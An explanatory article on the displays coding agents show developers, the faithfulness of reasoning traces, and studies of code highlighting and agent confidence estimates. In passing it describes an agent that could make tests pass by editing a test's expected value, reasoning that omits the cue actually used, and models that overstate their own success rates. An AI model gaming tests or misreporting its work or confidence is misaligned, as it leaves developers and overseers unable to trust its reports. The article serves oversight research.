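# What developers see of an AI agent's reasoning, confidence and changes, and whether the reasoning shown is the reasoning used

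## What a developer sees while a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop to complete a programming task. Software around the model passes on a developer's request, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or running a command, and feeds the results back. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin all work this way. Since an agent can change many files before anyone looks at them, these products have displays that help developers follow and judge the work. They show text that presents the model's reasoning, a list of its actions, a comparison of old and new code and, in a few cases, an estimate of the chance of success. They also include a control for undoing what the agent did.

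Some displays are records that the surrounding software makes as it carries out an action. The model writes the others. Much of what a developer can safely infer from a display depends on which of the two produced it. With reasoning text, it is also unclear whether the reasons shown influenced the code that followed.

### The agent loop, on a failing test

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a coding agent into "models that reason and tools that act", and calls the layer that supplies the tools and manages the text the model receives the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that OpenAI's agent repeats. The harness sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to perform one action. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output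 to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message and no further calls.

Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A note at the top of the file `shipping.py` states the rule, but the code tests whether the total is greater than 50, so an order of exactly 50 euros still costs 4.90 euros to ship. One of the project's twelve tests covers this case and fails. A colleague has left the comment "should be >=" beside the test. The developer asks the agent to fix the failing test.

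The harness first creates a checkpoint, a saved state to which the tool can later return. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's glossary, each prompt that sets the agent to work creates one, and the harness copies files before every edit. Then text begins to appear, in grey italics if the tool is Claude Code, to the effect that the test suite should run before anything else. Text that a model writes before or between its answers and actions is its reasoning trace, which many researchers call its chain of thought. Below it stands the first tool call, the command `pytest`, with its output: one test failed, eleven passed. Two more calls read `shipping.py` and the test file, and a second stretch of reasoning follows. The shop's rule includes orders of exactly 50 euros, it runs, and the comparison wrongly excludes them. The agent then edits one line, which the screen presents as a diff, the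 old version above the new:

```diff
- if total > 50:
+ if total >= 50:
```

Whether the developer has to approve this edit depends on the settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness requests approval before file edits and shell commands. In Auto mode, the default in recent versions for sessions in the terminal and Microsoft's editor VS Code, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. The agent runs the tests again, all twelve pass, and it reports in a closing message that it has corrected the boundary condition. A developer using Copilot in VS Code can now choose Keep or Undo beside the changed line. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, these pending edits are already on disk, so Keep only clears the mark of an unreviewed change.

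Anthropic works through nearly the same task in its guide for programmers who build on Claude Code's loop. The agent there takes four passes, three with tool calls and a last one with only text. Each block of text and each tool call reaches the programmer's software as a separate message, and tool results arrive in a different type of message. Any program that displays a session can therefore separate the tool results supplied by the harness from what the model wrote.

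| On the screen | Where it comes from | How a developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model generates it | No record in the session settles it |
| Tool call and its output | The model writes the request; the harness executes it and records the output | Run the command again |
| Diff | Software computes it from the old and new file | Compare the files |
| Checkpoint | The harness saves it | Restore it and inspect the result |
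| Closing message | The model generates it | Compare its claims with the recorded output |
| Stated confidence | The model generates it | Compare many scores with many outcomes |

### Records of actions and accounts of motives

A mutation trail is the ordered record of the changes an agent made to files, data or settings. The term is not standard. Microsoft's documentation uses "working set", "pending edits" and "Changes view", and elsewhere developers see the terms "edit history", "session diffs" or "provenance". In Claude Code, the trail is part of the transcript, a plain-text file in which the harness stores every message, tool use and result.

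An entry in such a trail can be wrong or missing, but a developer can check it against other evidence. If the log contains an edit to `shipping.py`, the file on disk should contain the new line, and Git, the version-control program that many projects use, will list the difference without any help from the agent. A developer can also check what the closing message says about the agent's actions. The model generates a sentence such as "All twelve tests pass", but the developer can compare it with the recorded output of `pytest`. Missing changes can be found too. VS Code's working set covers only changes from supported editing tools and omits those that an agent makes through terminal commands, and Microsoft advises developers to look for these in the editor's Source Control view.

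The sentence about the shop's rule gives a reason for the edit, but the agent had also read a comment that gave the answer away, and the reasoning trace does not mention it. The log shows that the model received the comment. It does not show whether the comment, the rule or the expected value in the test led to the edit, because all three lead to the same edit. A developer could repeat the task, say twenty times with the comment and twenty times without. If the two sets of edits differed, that would be good evidence that comments of this kind sway the model, but it would only make it likely that the comment influenced the original run.

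Some of what influences an agent comes from the tool itself rather than from the developer or the project. Claude Code, for example, adds context to the conversation, including instructions about the attribution lines in a commit (a saved set of changes in Git). Anthropic tells users that when Claude follows a rule they did not write, the rule may have come from this added context.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, puts more trust in stated reasons. It points out that a diff contains only the outcome of an agent's work and omits the plans, tool calls and decisions across files that led to it. It proposes capturing the reasoning along with each tool call, arranging both in a graph, and comparing the stated intent at each node with the project's architectural rules. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to speed up a product catalogue. The agent writes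 a database query directly into the code that handles web requests, although the project's rules send all such queries through a separate layer. The tests pass and the diff looks harmless, but the captured reasoning contains a plan to query the database directly "for lower latency". The paper treats this reasoning as an auditable record of the agent's decisions.

A reviewer here can audit the text of the agent's reasoning, but can only assume that the goal of lower latency explains the query. The paper offers a framework and an invented scenario, and does not test this assumption. The example doesn't depend on it, because a reviewer who knows the rule, or a program that enforces it, could find the forbidden query in the code whatever reason the agent gave. The reasoning is still useful for showing a reviewer where to look, but it becomes risky when the reviewer takes the absence of a suspicious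 reason as a sign that the code is fine.

Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper on the neglect of users in coding-agent research, supply a way to say whether a display helps. They define verification as a user's ability to assess whether an agent's outputs are correct, and they count code, execution traces and intermediate reasoning among the materials for it. Their measure is

V = E[A(s, y)],

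where s is the user's verdict on a piece of work, y is the true verdict, A measures how well the two agree, and E takes the average over tasks. By this standard a reasoning display that makes people feel better informed achieves nothing unless their verdicts also become more accurate, and one that makes a bad edit more persuasive does harm.

Wang and colleagues caution that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they capture what was wanted. In the shipping example, the test existed before the agent started, so passing it is some evidence that the code is correct. If the agent had instead changed the test's expected cost from 0 to 4.90, all twelve tests would also have passed, but the diff would have shown the change.

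### Faithfulness and the two gaps

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning names the factors and steps that produced the output. It is separate from both correctness and readability. The sentence about the shop's rule is true and the edit is right, but the reasoning is unfaithful if the colleague's comment led the model to make the edit. A model might also misread the rule as applying from 60 euros, write that down and edit the code accordingly, which would be faithful reasoning behind wrong code. Hard-to-read fragments may name exactly the factors that mattered, while a fluent paragraph may leave them out with no sign of the omission in its style.

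Whether stated reasoning is faithful depends on what happens inside the model. Software first translates the prompt into tokens, which Bolin describes as integers that index into the model's vocabulary; a token typically stands for a word or part of one. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. To produce each token, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can try to read a particular piece of information from these activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on examples. For instance, a probe trained on activations from many runs with and without the comment in the test file might learn to distinguish the two kinds of run. Success would show that the activations contain information about the comment, but not that the model used it.

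The reasoning a developer sees may not be the text the model wrote. Some products replace the reasoning trace with a reasoning summary, a shorter text made from it. Bolin gives an example from Codex, in which an item of reasoning contains a readable summary and a field of encrypted content. Codex sends both back with its next request. OpenAI's server can decrypt the field, so the model can draw on its earlier reasoning, but the developer can read only the summary. In Anthropic's developer kit, a setting controls whether developers receive the text of the model's thinking at all.

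The other gap is between the text the model writes and the computation inside the model. Showing every reasoning trace in full would close the gap between summary and trace, but not this one, because the trace is itself an output of that computation. The model also processes its earlier tokens when it produces the next ones, so the written steps may well guide the result. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do in a given case.

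The colleague's comment could be lost in either gap. The model might write in its trace that it is following the comment, but the summary might leave that out, so the developer would see a misleading account of a faithful trace. Or the comment might shape the edit without appearing in the trace, and then even a perfect summary could not recover it.

### Which displays current products offer

Reasoning text, tool calls, diffs and checkpoints are now common features of coding agents. Claude Code has all four, and Codex streams reasoning summaries. Copilot's chat in VS Code has shown Claude models' thinking tokens since version 0.37 (February 2026), according to the changelog that CoCalc reproduces. GitHub (2026) has added running times for tool calls to Copilot's command-line version, so developers can spot a slow command while it is still running.

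Checkpoints work differently in different products. VS Code takes a snapshot of the affected files before it processes each request. Cursor creates a checkpoint for every prompt on which the agent changes code, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3*. Cursor's documentation from 2025 adds that checkpoints track only the agent's changes and are no substitute for version control. A rollback restores the files to an earlier checkpoint. Claude Code and Copilot's command-line version call this rewind, and Copilot's rewind keeps edits made after Copilot's own. None of these mechanisms can reverse everything an agent can do. For example, checkpoints in Claude Code and VS Code can't undo changes to a remote database.

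Confidence scores, numbers offered as the probability that a piece of code or a whole task is correct, are rarer. Most work on scores for whole tasks is still research, and neither Anthropic's guide to Claude Code nor Microsoft's guide to reviewing changes lists one. Devin, an agent made by Cognition, does rate its confidence. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced a three-colour rating, which the agent gives at the start of a session, after it has made a plan, and when it answers a question about the code. Cognition's current instructions apply the same colours to tickets, the written requests in a team's task list. Green means that Devin can handle the ticket alone, yellow that it has questions, and red that a human engineer should take it. A team can also let a green label start a second session that begins the work, in which case the rating replaces a developer's decision.

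Devin gives these ratings before it writes any code. A green mark on the shipping bug's ticket would therefore be a prediction that Devin can repair the comparison, not an assessment of the repaired line. Cognition reports that tasks rated green are twice as likely as those rated red to end in a merged pull request (a proposed change that the team accepts). That suggests the colours separate easier tasks from harder ones to some extent. But the company does not give the underlying rates, which could be 80 and 40 per cent or 20 and 10, so a developer cannot tell how often green tasks fail. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of success, particularly if the people deciding on the change have already seen the colour.

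## Highlighting uncertain code: a test with 30 programmers

Devin's colours rate a whole task before any code exists. Other displays highlight the parts of finished code that deserve a second look, much as a spell checker underlines words. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested such highlights on code they retrieved from OpenAI's Codex in June 2022. Codex was then a model that completed a piece of code in one go, not the agent that now has the name, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. The study's main comparison, between two ways of choosing what to highlight, still matters for any tool that marks doubtful code.

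### Improbable tokens and likely edits

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the chosen token is called its generation probability. Obtaining it takes almost no extra computation because the model calculates it anyway, and OpenAI's online playground already had an option to highlight tokens by generation probability.

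A low generation probability means that the text could easily have continued in another way, which is often harmless. Suppose a model is writing the shipping function and needs a name for the order's total. It might assign 0.35 to `total`, 0.25 to `amount` and 0.2 to `order_total`. Any of these names would work, but each has a low probability. A common mistake, however, can have a high probability, because generation probability measures only how likely the text is. If most similar code in the training data uses `>`, the model might assign that symbol 0.9 when it compares the total with 50, and the error for orders of exactly 50 euros would get no highlight.

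Vasconcelos and colleagues illustrate this with a function that contains "1" where it should have "-1". Highlights based on generation probability mark the function's name, because many other names were possible, and miss the "1".

Their alternative was to estimate how likely a programmer is to change or delete each token. They gave nine programmers Codex's completions along with unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's results) and asked them to correct the code. Six of them worked on each task, and a token's score was the fraction of the six who edited it. The researchers call this an edit model, but it only tallies edits to a few completions, so it cannot score any other code. They highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters across the three tasks of the main study. To make the comparison fair, they set the cut-off for generation probability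 at 0.694, which highlighted 205 characters.

The two methods marked very different code. In the Base 7 task, Codex had to convert numbers to base 7 and added a superfluous "0" to every result. The edit model highlighted only this "0", while generation probability highlighted correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`. In a second task, finding the most common word in a text, the edit model marked exactly the two errors. Generation probability marked one of them, along with a comment and some correct code. The third task, Ugly Number, was to test whether a number's only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Codex used syntax that doesn't exist in Python and named the function `is_ugly` instead of `isUgly`, a naming error that the probability highlights missed.

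### What changed with the highlights

Thirty programmers at a large American technology company did all three tasks, one without highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with tokens likely to be edited highlighted. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which display went with which task. Everyone saw the same completion for a given task, could run the unit tests at any time, and had at most ten minutes.

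| Average | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

The minutes are those in the paper's table of results. Its text gives 9.27, 9.61 and 8.59, a discrepancy too small to matter.

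Programmers were significantly faster with the edit model's highlights than with highlights on improbable tokens (p = 0.003). They were also faster than with no highlights, but not significantly (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant either (p = 0.145). For characters added, the only significant difference was between the edit model's highlights and no highlights (p = 0.010). Highlights on improbable tokens brought no significant benefit over no highlights on any of these measures.

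Programmers changed highlighted tokens significantly more often than other tokens under both methods. That alone doesn't show that highlighting had an effect, since the edit model picks out tokens that people tend to change anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore compared the same tokens with and without highlighting. Of the tokens chosen by the edit model, 53.5 per cent stayed in the code without highlighting and 35.3 per cent with it. For improbable tokens the figures were 76.8 and 73.9 per cent. Highlighting seems to have prompted edits mainly where there was something plausible to fix.

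### How far the favourable result goes

The edit model was based on people's corrections to the same completions that the thirty programmers then received, an advantage no product could have. In two of the three tasks, its highlights were close to an answer key. The experiment supports the claim that accurate highlights help, but does not show whether software can produce highlights this accurate for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a best case, and suggest training a general edit model on the records that completion tools keep of users' changes. Those records would include changes made for taste, such as renaming a variable, and would omit errors that people tend to overlook.

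The ten-minute limit also makes the averages hard to interpret. It cut off 70 per cent of participants without highlights, 70 per cent with improbable tokens highlighted, and 44 per cent with the edit model's highlights. The researchers suspect that the time difference between the two kinds of highlight would have been larger without the limit. The limit also lowered the test results. In Base 7 and the word-counting task, everyone who finished early passed all the tests under every condition. In Ugly Number, early finishers passed all the tests without highlights but only half of them with the edit model's highlights. The researchers do not report how many people finished Ugly Number early, and there may have been very few.

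The Base 7 task shows how even good highlights could mislead. Deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass the unit tests, but the code still failed in one edge case that neither the tests nor the highlights covered. Three of nine participants with the edit model submitted code with this fault, as did three of ten with improbable tokens highlighted and two of eleven without highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the mistake. Those who made it with the edit model submitted sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 without highlights and 9.05 with improbable tokens. They may have relied too much on the highlights, or they may just have reached the same error faster.

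Highlights cannot mark missing code, yet several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct. The researchers worry that people who once trusted the completion too much may come to trust the highlights too much.

### What the programmers wanted

Participants rated even the edit model's highlights as roughly neutral for usefulness. Some didn't know whether to delete the marked token, add something to it or rewrite the line, and many asked for an explanation of what made the code uncertain.

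In interviews, the researchers showed the programmers other designs. The programmers had little enthusiasm for a single score for the whole completion because it doesn't help locate errors, and one expected to throw away any completion with a low score. Exact probabilities beside each token were even less popular. Several people liked darker and lighter shading, which would help them decide where to look first in a long file, but they didn't want much of it. One said, "I don't want to see a sea of color in front of me." Some proposed marking whole lines or blocks. Most disliked highlights that updated automatically during editing, and suggested a button to refresh them or a slider to adjust their sensitivity.

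Participants also saw little use in a menu of alternative tokens, because they could type such small changes themselves. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, had more success with a similar menu. Their completion tool generates the rest of the line for each token that the model might have written instead. A second model then assesses whether the change would matter, for example to security, and writes a short explanation. The tool highlights only the few places with an important alternative, so it does not highlight a choice between variable names.

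Eighteen programmers used HiLDe and an ordinary completion assistant on tasks the researchers chose because the model tended to write insecure code for them. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a 31 per cent reduction (p = 0.01). They also took about twice as long to accept a completion with HiLDe. In one task, the ordinary assistant suggested only a weak method of protecting passwords, and everyone who used it submitted insecure password code. HiLDe's menu included stronger methods. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the alternatives and explanations, but it suggests that people will use a menu of small changes when they can see what each would do.

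### Confidence by token and line since 2023

Many researchers have looked for a better signal than raw generation probability. A common practice is to average the probabilities of all tokens in an output, but an average can hide a single doubtful token. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.2, the average is still 0.98. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes using the lowest probability, the average of the lowest few, or a score weighted by the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts. The lowest probability would reveal the doubtful token in this example, but it would also flag a variable name that was improbable only because many other names would have worked.

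Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, did use the minimum to score lines, but it was not enough. They collected programs by GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had stronger models repair the faulty ones with as few changes as possible, and counted the tokens that had to change as errors. One of their examples, like the shipping bug, has a single wrong token, a `>=`. This way of identifying errors depends on the tests rather than on people noticing mistakes and leaving matters of taste alone. With the unit tests from Base 7, it would have missed the edge case too.

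The researchers used a skill score to measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the observed success rate. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every line the same average probability. For lines written by GPT-4o, generation probability scored −0.34, worse than that baseline. It was also weak at discrimination, or telling correct lines from faulty ones. When a correct line and a faulty line were chosen at random, the correct one had the higher generation probability only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

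A probe did better, with a skill score of 0.17. It used the activations of a small separate model that processed the finished code, so its success is not evidence of what GPT-4o computed while writing. On functions from real GitHub projects, which the probe had not been trained on, its score fell to 0.06. The best method there was to have GPT-4o write each function five more times and count how often each token reappeared. This reached 0.19, but only after the researchers rescaled the scores using known outcomes from the same collection. Gros and Devanbu add that how to show such scores to developers needs further study.

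In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied seven models that classify existing code as vulnerable or defective, using 13 measures of uncertainty. Standard rescaling often improved calibration but did not reliably help in choosing which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person. This can happen because a method that applies one rising curve to all scores keeps them in the same order. It may correct an inflated 0.95 to 0.7, but a wrong answer at the top of the list stays there. A developer who reviews only the lowest-scoring tenth of the code would review the same tenth as before.

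Security flaws are particularly hard to detect from generation probability, because insecure code can be entirely conventional. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) gave models 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. GPT-4o-mini's confidence, computed from token probabilities, averaged above 0.9, but only 12 to 15 per cent of its programs both worked and resisted the test attacks.

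The researchers also asked the models to state the probability that their code was secure. In the paper's main comparison, 33.9 per cent of all GPT-4o-mini's programs failed even though the model had stated a confidence of at least 0.8. Since so few programs succeeded, at least 70 per cent of the high-confidence programs must have failed. Another table gives the 33.9 per cent figure as 16.9 per cent, without explanation, but even then more than half of the high-confidence programs would have failed.

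Part of this overconfidence comes from the prompt, which told the model to assume that the code worked, although Siddiq and colleagues counted programs that didn't work as insecure. When they kept only working programs, the average gap between stated confidence and observed success fell from 0.46 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.25 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap was larger, about 0.7 for all three models in the study, when the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects with many files. Many of the patched projects could not be built, but the gap was still about 0.5 among those that could.

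## Asking coding agents for their chance of success

Highlighted tokens are meant for a developer who is already reading the code. A developer who hands whole tasks to an agent must first decide which patches (sets of changes to a project's code) to read closely, and a single estimate of each patch's chance of being correct would be more useful for that. The simplest way to get one is to ask a model. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models for such estimates on 100 programming tasks, and the estimates were far too high. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave its finished patches an average 77 per cent chance of being correct, but only 22 per cent were.

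The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, which takes problems from real software projects and uses tests to decide whether a patch is correct. The tasks are fairly large, requiring changes to an average of 107 lines in about four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 per cent of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22 per cent. The researchers asked each model to estimate the probability of success for its own attempts.

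### What each estimator could see

The estimator was a separate agent with its own instructions. Before the work began, it had the task description and the project's files. It could search the files and read the version history but could not edit or run anything. Kaddour and colleagues set this limit because an agent that had begun a solution might judge the task by its own half-finished attempt.

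After 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps, the estimator received the task-solving agent's actions and reasoning so far and gave a probability of success. The prompt included questions about whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. A product could not copy this schedule exactly, because the total number of steps is unknown until the run ends.

After the work was finished, the estimator received the task description and the patch, already applied to the project's files. A variant received the same material but was told to look for bugs and report them before giving a number. Both estimators had read-only access, so they could not see the test results. The experiment therefore measures how well a model judges a patch by reading it, and an estimator that can run tests might do better.

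### Four measures, tried on ten patches

Suppose an agent writes ten patches for the online shop. It gives six of them a 0.9 probability of being correct, and three of those are correct. It gives the other four a probability of 0.6, and one of those is correct.

Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of correct patches. Here it is 0.78 minus 0.4, or 0.38.

Calibration error, in full expected calibration error or ECE, makes the same comparison within groups of patches that have similar stated probabilities:

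ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

The sum runs over the groups. N is the number of patches, n_b the number in group b, y_b the share of that group that is correct and c_b its average stated probability. For the ten patches, this gives 0.6 × |0.5 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.6| = 0.38. The ECE equals the overconfidence here because the agent's average stated probability was too high in both groups. If it had been too low in one, the errors would have partly cancelled out in the overconfidence but not in the ECE.

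The Brier score is the average squared distance between each stated probability c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct patch and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A patch rated 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is correct. The ten patches score 0.37, where 0 would be perfect.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination by comparing pairs, as Gros and Devanbu did with lines of code. Here each pair has one correct and one wrong patch, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct patch scores higher, with ties counted as half. The four correct and six wrong patches form 24 pairs. The correct patch scores higher in 9, ties in 12 and scores lower in 3, so AUROC is (9 + 12/2) / 24, or 0.625. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

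If the agent had stated 0.4 for every patch, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.24, better than before, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of 120 papers, that a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in choosing which outputs to trust.

### Stated and actual success

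| Model (actual success) | When asked | Average stated | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
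| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Some of the stated averages here are sums of a model's actual success rate and the overconfidence in the paper's table.

All nine averages are too high, by 20 to 77 percentage points. A developer who knew only a model's success rate and used it as the estimate for every patch would have had Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Each is better than any score that model got by examining the task or the patch.

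The errors also leaned towards overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11 per cent of those for successful attempts were below 0.3.

In all three models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those from the ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one task, on a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, one of the models (the paper does not say which) estimated a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand because the exact name of a Chromium setting would be hard to know. The reviewer judged the finished logic sound and estimated 82 per cent, but the patch failed. The differences in AUROC are too small to confirm this explanation.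 For Claude, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

Asking another company's model may not help much. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction for 87 per cent of tasks, counting estimates above 50 per cent as predictions of success and those below as predictions of failure. Only 13 per cent of these unanimous predictions were right. In a smaller test with 25 patches, GPT estimated an average chance of success of 74 per cent for its own patches and 51 per cent for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 91 per cent for GPT's patches and 72 per cent for its own. The estimates were too high in every combination, so models' preference for their own work can't be the main cause of the overestimates.

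### Confidence that falls during the work

Between the first and last checkpoints, average confidence fell from 67 to 47 per cent for GPT, from 87 to 67 for Gemini and from 58 to 17 for Claude. It fell in 71 per cent of GPT's runs and 97 per cent of Claude's. Confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, and the two averages stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. The drop may look like a sign that the task proved harder than it seemed, but it is not a good early warning of failure.

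Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), a weak link with the outcome in the wrong direction (p = 0.04). Gemini's AUROC did rise, from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the others, but the size of its drop in confidence was not significantly related to success.

Measuring calibration alone would have made the results look better. GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 over the run, but only because its average confidence moved closer to 35 per cent. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both the start and the end. Claude's average confidence ended below its success rate. A rule that stopped any run with confidence under 20 per cent at the last checkpoint would probably have ended many runs that would have succeeded.

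### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered their average estimates by 12 to 15 points and gave the best calibration of the three main methods for every model. One patch that failed was meant to add an identifier to search results from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition to a list of fields and gave the patch an 85 per cent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the field further through the code, found that a later function would drop it from the response, and gave 25 per cent.

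In that example, the instruction uncovered a real fault. It could also improve calibration without uncovering one, because when most patches fail, any change that lowers all the estimates has that effect. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how much the estimates fell for correct and wrong patches. GPT's fell by 0.11 for correct patches and 0.12 for wrong ones, so that reviewer was more pessimistic about correct and wrong patches alike. Gemini's fell by 0.05 and 0.18, and Claude's by 0.08 and 0.16, which suggests that those reviewers did find some of the faults. With so few patches, however, chance could explain the differences (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The search for bugs cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary review.

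### Why rescaling does not improve the ranking

If an agent is consistently too optimistic, a developer can correct its numbers using past results. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into more realistic ones. In one form it is

c′ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), σ is the logistic function that turns the result back into a probability, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the known outcomes. As long as a is positive, this is a rising curve of the kind described earlier, which leaves the order of the patches unchanged. When the original scores say little about success, the fit makes a small, and all the new scores end up close to the average success rate.

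For example, suppose the developer replaces every 0.9 given for the ten patches with 0.5 and every 0.6 with 0.25, which are the success rates in the two groups.

| Scores for the ten patches | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| Rescaled (0.5 and 0.25) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 for every patch | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Rescaling removes the calibration error entirely, but the same six patches stay at the top of the list, and half of them are still wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT's estimates from the ordinary review. Platt scaling reduced the estimates' calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from looking for bugs, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The paper doesn't mention testing the fitted curve on separate tasks, and the error would probably be larger on new ones.

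### Setting a threshold for automatic acceptance

Developers could use these scores to accept high-scoring patches automatically and send the rest to a person. With a threshold of 0.7, most of the accepted patches would have been wrong. Across the three models, about 216 of the 300 patches were wrong, and the ordinary review gave roughly 156 of those (72 per cent) a score of at least 0.7. Even if all 84 correct patches had also scored that high, about 65 per cent of the accepted patches would have been wrong, compared with 72 per cent if all 300 had been accepted unread. With the search for bugs, more than half of the accepted patches would still have been wrong.

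A stricter threshold for accepting patches does not necessarily help. Most of Gemini's estimates were close to 100 per cent, but only about a fifth of the patches with those estimates were correct, no better than its overall rate. Rescaling the estimates would at least reveal the problem. If no rescaled estimate is above 50 per cent, a rule that requires 90 per cent will reject every patch, and a person will have to review them all.

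The two kinds of error cause different problems, as a hypothetical case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. A team uses an agent to review proposed changes, and automatically blocks a change when the agent is more than 85 per cent confident that it has found a bug. Only 55 per cent of the warnings given 90 per cent confidence are right, so the rule blocks dozens of sound changes. Rescaling would correct the percentages, but it wouldn't help if the agent gave almost every warning about 70 per cent, because the team still couldn't tell which ones to act on. Good ranking with poor calibration is easier to handle, because the team could act automatically on the most confident half of the warnings and have people check the rest.

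For either use, a team needs results from its own projects. Rathnasuriya and Yang found no uncertainty measure that was reliable across all the tasks and code models they studied, and they recommend checking both calibration and ranking for each combination. These checks take a fair amount of data. If a team checked 60 patches above its threshold and found no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be about 5 per cent.

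Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, put a threshold into a working agent and apply it to single actions rather than finished patches. A small open model reads the agent's output and assigns each token a probability. A statistical model uses these to estimate the probability that the next piece of code will run without an error. If the estimate is too low, the software blocks the action and prompts the agent to try another plan. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, this method had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence.

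The threshold reduced the share of actions that ended in an error from 21 to 15 per cent and cut token use by 14 per cent. But the share of tasks the agent solved fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Grotov and Malykh attribute the fall to new plans that did no better and to the 14 per cent of workable actions that the software blocked by mistake. Wrong code can also run without an error. The shipping function with `>` does, so it would probably pass this check.

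### Limits of the study and results for later models

Kaddour and colleagues' main result, that the models were overconfident, is much better supported than their comparisons between methods. A hundred tasks are plenty to distinguish a predicted success rate of 73 per cent from an actual rate of 35. But Gemini's AUROC results depend on just 22 correct patches, and most of the paper's AUROC intervals include 0.5, the value for guessing.

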